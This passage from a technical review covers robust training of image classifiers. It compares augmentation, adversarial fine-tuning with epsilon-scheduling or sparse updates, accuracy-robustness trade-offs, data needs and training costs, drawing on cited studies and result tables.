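On real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the average gain was only 0.1 points for DeepLabV3+ and 0.7 for another segmentation system.

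Yang and colleagues also found that AugMix, Mixup and a modern training recipe improve robustness almost entirely in the later layers. If fine-tuning changes those layers most, this could help explain why the gains from augmentation fade so much after transfer, but none of these studies tested that link.

### Foundation-model embeddings under common edits

Many developers now build on foundation models, large general-purpose networks such as CLIP, without changing their weights. The model turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that a classifier or other program uses. If a harmless edit moves the embedding far enough, the program may give a different answer.

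Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured this movement in four CLIP models and two models from Meta's DINOv2 family. They applied nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression, brightness changes, fog and blur, each at several strengths. Their main measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions of a picture. Every embedding has length 1, so the radius runs from 0, when the edits leave the embedding unchanged, to 1, when the embeddings spread evenly in all directions.

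For example, if three embeddings in two dimensions point 120 degrees apart, the smallest circle around them has a radius of 1, the worst possible value. A simpler measure, based on the largest angle between any two embeddings, gives 0.75 on the same scale and so understates the spread of the group.

Liu and colleagues found that common edits often moved the embeddings considerably. CLIP's vision transformers were more stable than its ResNets of similar size for every kind of edit. The movement also affected later tasks. Glass blur, for example, reduced the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. Average accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so a developer could fit a line on some labelled pictures and use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled ones. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with one loss term for stable embeddings and another for usefulness in later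 tasks. They report that the embeddings became more stable without becoming less useful.

### Raising the attack radius gradually

Most public pre-trained networks were not adversarially trained, so developers who need protection against attacks often have to add adversarial training during fine-tuning. The usual method applies the full perturbation radius from the first step. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, show that this often prevents the network from learning the new task. A Swin transformer fine-tuned this way with a radius of 4/255 on photographs of aircraft models reached only 7.7% clean accuracy.

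The problem seems to arise early in training. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first pass through the data. In 50-pass runs of adversarial fine-tuning at a radius of 4/255, accuracy did not start rising until about pass 10 on Caltech-256, pass 25 on car models and after pass 30 on aircraft. Final accuracy was much lower when the delay was longer.

Ngnawé and colleagues' remedy, epsilon-scheduling, changes the radius during training. With a target radius ε and 50 passes, the radius at pass t is:

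- 0 for t < 12
- ε · (t − 12)/25 for 12 ≤ t < 37
- ε for t ≥ 37

If the target is 8/255, the radius at pass 22 is 3.2/255. The network first learns the task on ordinary pictures and then trains on gradually stronger attacks. The increase has to be gradual because switching directly from zero to the full radius usually made accuracy collapse, and accuracy recovered only if the switch came early.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested six ordinary backbones on five data sets, at radii of 4/255 and 8/255. Scheduling improved clean accuracy in all 60 cases. A fixed radius gave higher adversarial accuracy in nine of the 30 cases at 4/255, while scheduling improved it in all but three of the 30 at 8/255. Scheduling also raised the average accuracy over all radii from zero to the target in every case. This average is useful if attackers use changes of varying size, but it can hide a loss at the full radius.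 For the Swin transformer on dog breeds at 4/255, the average rose from 44.2% to 48.5% while adversarial accuracy at the full radius fell from 26.9% to 24.3%.

Their tests on backbones with adversarial pre-training also allow a comparison between the two stages. The table gives clean accuracy followed by adversarial accuracy at 4/255 for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network:

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning radius | Aircraft | Caltech-256 | Cars |
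|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fixed | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.3% / 61.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
| Ordinary | Scheduled | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
| Adversarial | Fixed | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
| Adversarial | Scheduled | 80.2% / 49.7% | 87.9% / 66.9% | 88.4% / 63.9% |

With scheduling, an ordinary backbone has about the same clean accuracy as a robust one, or better. But when each backbone uses the schedule that gives it the highest adversarial accuracy, adversarial pre-training adds 24 points of adversarial accuracy on aircraft, 11 on cars and 6 on Caltech-256. Adversarial training therefore protects best when used in both pre-training and fine-tuning. Scheduling is clearly better only with an ordinary backbone, because with a robust one it raises clean accuracy but lowers adversarial accuracy.

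### Updating a small share of the weights

Adversarial fine-tuning may not need to change the whole network. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) run one pass of adversarial training to measure how strongly the loss under attack depends on each weight. They then update only the 5% of weights in the main layers that the loss depends on most, and leave the rest at their pre-trained values.

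The comparison is with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices to each chosen weight matrix. The results are for a vision transformer under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Weights updated | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attack | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.0% | 41.2% | 58.8% | 14.9% |
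| LoRA | 79.5% | 38.6% | 55.5% | 4.9% |
| Selected 5% | 82.6% | 41.6% | 54.4% | 14.3% |

Accuracy depends heavily on which weights are updated. Updating a random 5% gave 52.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11.9% under a PGD attack, compared with 82.6% and 44.4% for the selected weights. The selected weights, which Wang and colleagues call critical for robustness, also matter for ordinary recognition. Setting the top 5% to zero in a fully fine-tuned network cut adversarial accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7% and clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%.

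Adversarial fine-tuning against attacks also made these networks less accurate on corrupted images, so it is a poor remedy for corruptions. On the most severe CIFAR-10 corruptions, accuracy without an attack fell from 77.0% to 69.6% after adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights and to 68.3% after the sparse version. On corrupted TinyImageNet images, it fell from 35.2% to 19.5% and 17.7%, respectively. The radius of 8/255 is well above the values that work best for corruptions when training from scratch, so a smaller radius might do less harm.

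### Augmentation before or during adaptation

For corruptions, augmentation during fine-tuning seems more dependable than augmentation in pre-training alone, provided that it suits the task. Yamada and Otani took a ResNet-50 pre-trained with PRIME, which randomly changes the colour, frequency content and geometry of images, and fine-tuned it on ADE20K with and without PRIME. They left out the geometric changes during fine-tuning because these would have moved objects away from their pixel labels. Using PRIME again raised the segmentation score from 28.6% to 30.6% on corrupted images and from 40.6% to 40.9% on clean ones. The same procedure lowered both scores in object detection on COCO, perhaps because PRIME's default settings, designed for ImageNet classification, were unsuitable.

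Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Exploring the Design of Adaptation Protocols for Improved Generalization*, varied the stage of adaptation at which augmentation takes place. They adapted a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet pre-training to CIFAR-10, in some cases training the output layer alone before fine-tuning all the weights. STL-10 contains similar classes from a different source and serves as the shifted test. The figures are averages of three runs:

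| Output layer first | All weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | 95.6% | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| – | AugMix | 96.1% | 81.4% | 86.3% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 94.6% | 69.0% | 86.6% |
| AugMix | Ordinary | 94.5% | 71.4% | 86.6% |
| Ordinary | AugMix | 95.3% | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 96.1% | 74.4% | 89.1% |
| Adversarial | AugMix | 96.4% | 81.4% | 91.3% |

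AugMix improves accuracy on corrupted pictures mainly when all the weights are trained with it. Starting by training only the output layer raises accuracy on STL-10 but lowers it on corrupted pictures, and using AugMix in the second stage more than makes up for that loss.

The best overall combination uses both methods. In the adversarial version of the first stage, the program perturbs the values entering the output layer, rather than the pixels, to change the layer's prediction as much as possible, then trains the layer to keep its prediction stable. Trivedi and colleagues did not test the finished networks under attack, so the gains are shown only for corruptions and the shift to STL-10.

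Augmentation during fine-tuning can also be too narrow. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet transformer on 10,000 blurred or noisy ImageNet pictures. Training on strong blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed accuracy on noisy ones. Training on noise had almost no effect on accuracy on blurred pictures. Noise training did improve accuracy on blurred pictures in earlier studies of ResNets, which used far more training pictures, so the length of training or the architecture may matter. When fine-tuning is short, a developer has more reason to use varied types of damage than to rely on one type to protect against another.

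## Costs in clean accuracy, training data and computation

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, needs more training data and takes longer to run than simple data augmentation. These drawbacks are modest at the small perturbation radii suited to handling corruptions and much larger at the radii that protect against strong attacks.

### Features that an attacker can reverse

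An ordinary network can reach high accuracy by adding up many features that each correlate weakly with the label. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that a small change to the input can reverse some of these features. A robust network cannot rely on those features, so it loses the accuracy they provide.

They prove this for an artificial data set with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1.

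With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An L-infinity attack with a radius of 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature to the wrong side of zero, which cuts the average's accuracy to 0.1%. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

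No classifier can have both advantages. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on 1% of inputs, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of the 5% whose strong feature is wrong. On the rest of that 5%, its prediction must agree with the weak features instead of the strong one. An attacker can create the same conflict by reversing the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right. The classifier then gets at most a fifth of these attacked inputs right, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, a clean error rate of δ limits accuracy under attack to 19δ, which is 76% for a classifier with 96% clean accuracy.

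Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

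### Whether the loss is unavoidable

In this artificial data set, no classifier is both robust and more than 95% accurate, even with unlimited training data. Photographs may be different, because people recognise them despite changes too small to see, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier exists. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) also concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification, because pictures from different classes that are close enough to confuse are too rare to appear in the standard test sets. Neither argument shows how to train such a classifier.

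Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute part of the loss in clean accuracy to limited data. They show that an extra training example can increase a model's error even if its label is correct. Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of three input values, with weights (1, 0, 2), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1). Many sets of weights fit this example, and a method that picks the smallest weights chooses (0, 0, 2).

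Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, makes (0.5, 0.5, 2) the smallest weights that fit both examples. The first weight is closer to the truth than before, but the second is further away. If the first input value has a variance of 1 in the test data and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

The extra example could come from random augmentation instead of an attack, so augmentation can do harm even when it keeps labels correct. In this linear setting, the harm disappears once the training examples determine all the weights. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

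Their remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled pictures. A developer first trains an ordinary network on the labelled pictures and uses it to label the others, then trains a second network adversarially on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without label noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, this never increases the clean error. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a WideResNet-28-10, with 500,000 unlabelled pictures and a 20-step attack at 8/255:

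| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Without unlabelled pictures, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points compared with ordinary training. When both methods use the unlabelled pictures, the gap is 4.6 points, so this amount of extra data removes about two fifths of the loss. The PGD network trained with the extra pictures is only 3.4 points below the ordinary network trained without them, but this comparison understates the loss because ordinary training also benefits from the extra pictures.

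TRADES is a form of adversarial training that lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides the error under attack into natural error, on pictures the network gets wrong even without an attack, and boundary error, on pictures it gets wrong only when attacked. When trained without unlabelled pictures, the PGD network in the table has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%. TRADES raises the natural error to 16.0% and lowers the boundary error to 28.6%.

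*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap between adversarially trained and ordinary models. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, the paper's own analysis finds that with weak attacks, the gap first grows and then disappears as data increase. With attacks strong enough to change the correct label, the gap remains even with unlimited data.

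### Changes that cost little or no clean accuracy

Robust training does not lower clean accuracy for every kind of change. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on clean pictures, but 0.2% when an attacker could choose the worst combination from a grid. Training with random rotations and shifts raised these figures to 95.1% and 67.7%. Training on the worst of ten random draws raised accuracy under attack further, to 73.9%, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 95.0%.

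Pixel-level adversarial training also causes a fairly small loss of clean accuracy at the radii that work best against corruptions, at most 1.5 points in the L2 tests by Kireev and colleagues. AugMix lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, and with its consistency term it raised clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 86.6% to 88.4%. Adding RLAT to this version lowered clean accuracy to 87.1%.

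### Why robustness needs more examples

A training set that is large enough for high clean accuracy may be far too small for robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for two classes of Gaussian data whose centres lie at opposite points. With d input values and a suitable noise level, a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Reaching 99% under an L-infinity attack of radius ε takes a number of examples proportional to

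ε²√d

once the radius exceeds a small threshold. No learning method can do much better, since the proven minimum is smaller only by a constant and a factor of log d.

The reason is that a classifier trained on few examples has a small error in its estimate of every coordinate of the class centres. These errors mostly cancel on a clean input, but an attacker can make them all add up. Doubling the radius therefore quadruples the number of examples required. Going from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to the 150,528 of an ImageNet image multiplies that number by seven, ignoring the logarithmic factor.

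The lower bound holds even if the attacker must make the same change to every input in a class and cannot adapt that change to the classifier. It therefore also applies to the worst systematic shifts of this size, although a typical shift may be much easier to handle.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the data. If every input value is either −1 or +1, rounding each value removes any change smaller than 1, and the classifier needs no additional examples. The handwritten digits in MNIST are almost black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a rounding layer greatly reduced the number needed there but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

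Their other experiments show the same need for data in neural networks. An adversarially trained network classified attacked CIFAR-10 training pictures almost perfectly, but its test accuracy was about 87% on clean pictures and only 47% on attacked ones. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training pictures, accuracy on clean pictures levelled off with far fewer training examples than accuracy on attacked ones did.

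This explains why adversarial training is difficult on a small target data set. A few thousand labelled pictures may be enough to adapt a network to a new task but not to make it robust on that task. Reusing frozen robust features leaves less to learn, which fits the earlier finding that it works better than adversarial fine-tuning with very few pictures per class. Unlabelled pictures from the new task may also help. On CIFAR-10, the gain in clean accuracy from robust self-training over plain adversarial training was about three times as large with small labelled sets as with large ones.

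### Adversarial examples as extra data

Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found this effect most clearly on MNIST, where a good classifier should ignore small pixel changes anyway. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10. With more training data, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on both data sets.

A recent example comes from particle physics, where networks learn from simulated collisions. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to separate collisions that produce a Higgs boson from background events, using 30 measurements per event. Their attack changes individual events but keeps the distribution of each measurement, and the correlations between measurements, almost the same. Physicists' standard checks would therefore probably miss the changes, yet the attack altered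 89% of the network's predictions on average.

Bechtle and colleagues cut the training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000 to test adversarial events as extra training data. They trained a network on these 5,000 events, attacked them once, added the altered copies and trained a new network from scratch. The AUROC for separating Higgs events from background rose in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average.

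The gain is consistent but small, and the baseline had no augmentation, so randomly altered events might have helped as much. Bechtle and colleagues expect larger gains on more complex tasks but warn that adversarial training can lower performance on clean events when data are plentiful. Their attack needs enough events to estimate distributions and correlations, so it is unsuitable for very small data sets.

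### Medical images with known kinds of damage

In medical imaging, developers can often predict how images from another clinic or machine will differ. In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained ten network architectures to recognise pneumonia in 4,708 small chest X-rays. They kept the training set the same size by replacing between 20% and 100% of its images with copies altered by noise, contrast changes, blur, rotation or tilt.

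Networks trained only on unaltered pictures misclassified about 15.3% of clean test pictures. Altering 20% of the training pictures did not noticeably increase this error rate, and the rate rose by less than three percentage points unless at least 80% were altered. Altering 20% was enough to make the networks much more accurate on rotated, tilted and blurred pictures.

Chuah and colleagues also trained networks entirely on adversarial examples with a radius of 8/255. These networks did better than ordinary ones on noise and contrast changes, but their performance fell in the same way on rotation, tilt and blur. The researchers tested only one attack method and one radius. However, rotations of up to 90 degrees change pixels far more than any small radius allows, so a different radius would probably not have helped with rotation.

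A further experiment used five kinds of damage. Each kind altered a different 10% of the training pictures, leaving half undamaged, while each test picture had a 50% chance of receiving each kind. About 97% of the test pictures were therefore damaged, often in combinations absent from training. Augmentation lowered the error rate by 9.9 percentage points on the X-rays and by 5.2 on a set of breast ultrasound pictures with 545 training examples. The test used the same kinds of damage as training, at the same severities, so these results show the benefit of augmentation when the developer has predicted the damage correctly.

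### Counting passes through the network

Most of the computation in training consists of forward passes, which calculate the network's output and loss, and backward passes, which calculate gradients. Ordinary training needs one of each per picture at every step. Adding noise takes little computation and no further passes. Adversarial training needs a forward and a backward pass for each step of the attack, then another pair to update the weights.

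| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training or noise augmentation | 1 | 1 |
| AugMix without consistency term | 1 | 1 |
| One-step adversarial training or RLAT | 2 | 2 |
| AugMix with consistency term | 3 | 3 |
| Worst of ten random draws | 11 | 1 |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 11 | 11 |

AugMix with its consistency term needs more passes through the network than one-step adversarial training, so augmentation does not always take less computation. Hardware with enough memory can process AugMix's three versions of each picture at the same time, whereas the steps of an attack must run one after another.

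The number of attack steps also depends on the radius. Kireev and colleagues used one step for small radii but ten at 8/255 and 10/255, because one-step training can fail at large radii. Training a model to resist strong attacks therefore takes far more computation than the small-radius training that helps with corruptions.

### Measured training times

Kireev and colleagues timed their methods with a ResNet-18 on one V100 graphics processor, except for Fast PAT on ImageNet-100. That time comes from other researchers, who trained the larger ResNet-50 on four different processors.

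| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 hours | 3.9 hours |
| One-step adversarial | 1.3 hours | 5.8 hours |
| RLAT | 1.8 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Fast PAT | 9.4 hours | 120 hours |

One-step adversarial training took about 1.6 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times as long on ImageNet-100. It doubles the number of passes, but the training time did not double, probably because loading images and updating weights take the same time in both methods. Fast PAT, which uses ten-step attacks, took almost 12 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

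Tuning can take more computation than the attack. Kireev and colleagues test eight L2 radii on CIFAR-10, which takes more than ten hours at 1.3 hours per radius. Testing their five noise levels takes about four hours, at about 0.8 hours per level. A developer who already knows roughly which radius works can avoid most of the tuning time.

Passes through the classifier are a poor guide when another network creates the training pictures. In the snow and rain study, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues give the following costs per batch, where k is the number of random draws and T the number of attack steps:

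- **Random weather:** constant, with one run of the variation model
- **Worst of k draws:** proportional to k
- **Adversarial weather:** proportional to T
- **Worst of k draws followed by an attack:** proportional to k + T

Even training with random weather took longer than training with ten-step PGD on pixels, probably because the variation model is much larger than the classifier. Worst-of-ten training took longer still, and training with adversarial weather took the longest. None of these methods slows down the finished classifier.

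### Architecture and the amount of pre-training data

A developer can also choose a better architecture or start from a network pre-trained on more data. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared these options in ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet networks. Some were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images, and others were adversarially trained with an L-infinity radius of 4/255.

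The table gives results for medium-sized versions of three architectures. ViT is the standard vision transformer. The corruption score is 100 minus the mean corruption error, so higher is better in every column.

| Network and training | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 83.8% | 73.7% | 36.6% | 51.3% | 38.2% | 53.2 |
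| ConvNeXt, more data | 85.8% | 76.0% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 59.6 |
| ConvNeXt, adversarial | 77.1% | 64.9% | 12.2% | 56.8% | 43.6% | 38.8 |
| ViT, ordinary | 75.8% | 61.6% | 11.4% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 34.3 |
| ViT, more data | 84.6% | 73.9% | 44.5% | 56.8% | 43.0% | 57.5 |
| ViT, adversarial | 73.4% | 60.4% | 8.9% | 50.7% | 35.7% | 36.6 |
| Swin, ordinary | 83.4% | 72.3% | 35.8% | 46.6% | 32.4% | 45.6 |
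| Swin, more data | 85.1% | 75.2% | 51.8% | 59.1% | 45.1% | 56.4 |
| Swin, adversarial | 76.8% | 64.5% | 13.1% | 53.5% | 39.3% | 39.3 |

More pre-training data improved every score for all three networks. Renditions and sketches were the only test sets on which adversarial training helped all three, and more pre-training data helped more on those too. A smaller radius might have narrowed the difference, since the 4/255 used is above the values that worked best for ResNet-50 on these test sets.

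Liu and colleagues conclude that, within any given architecture, adversarial training reduces natural robustness while increasing robustness to attacks, but their figures include exceptions. Averaged over ten test sets, including clean pictures, adversarial training raised the medium-sized ViT from 35.8% to 39.1% and the small one from 34.0% to 35.2%. However, the ordinary ViTs are weak networks, and pre-training on more data raised the same averages to 51.9% and 44.6%, respectively.

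For ordinary photographs from a new source, more pre-training data therefore seems to improve accuracy more than either adversarial training or augmentation. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 2.3 to 12.3 points in the table, while DeepAugment with AugMix added only half a point to a ResNet-50. Pre-training can also be combined with strong augmentation, as in the usual training recipes for ConvNeXt and Swin. For a known corruption, suitable augmentation may still be more effective and need fewer resources, especially for a small network.

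Adding training data improves robustness less as data sets grow. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 study, compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measured how often altered images caused errors, using random perturbations, masks, inserted objects, common corruptions and changes of style. On average, ten times as much data lowered this rate by about 3.2%, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%.

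At that rate, the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures gives the same improvement as a tenfold increase in model size. The models also differ in architecture and training method, so these averages don't predict the effect of changing only the amount of data. The choice of pictures also matters, since some models trained on carefully selected data, including DINOv2, did better than some trained on much larger but less selective collections.

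These altered pictures were not made with the models' gradients, so the study does not show that scale protects against the attacks used in adversarial training. Liu and colleagues found adversarial training effective against those attacks, particularly on transformers. Their best Swin network kept more than 60% accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. Starting from a network pre-trained on a larger data set also sped up adversarial training.
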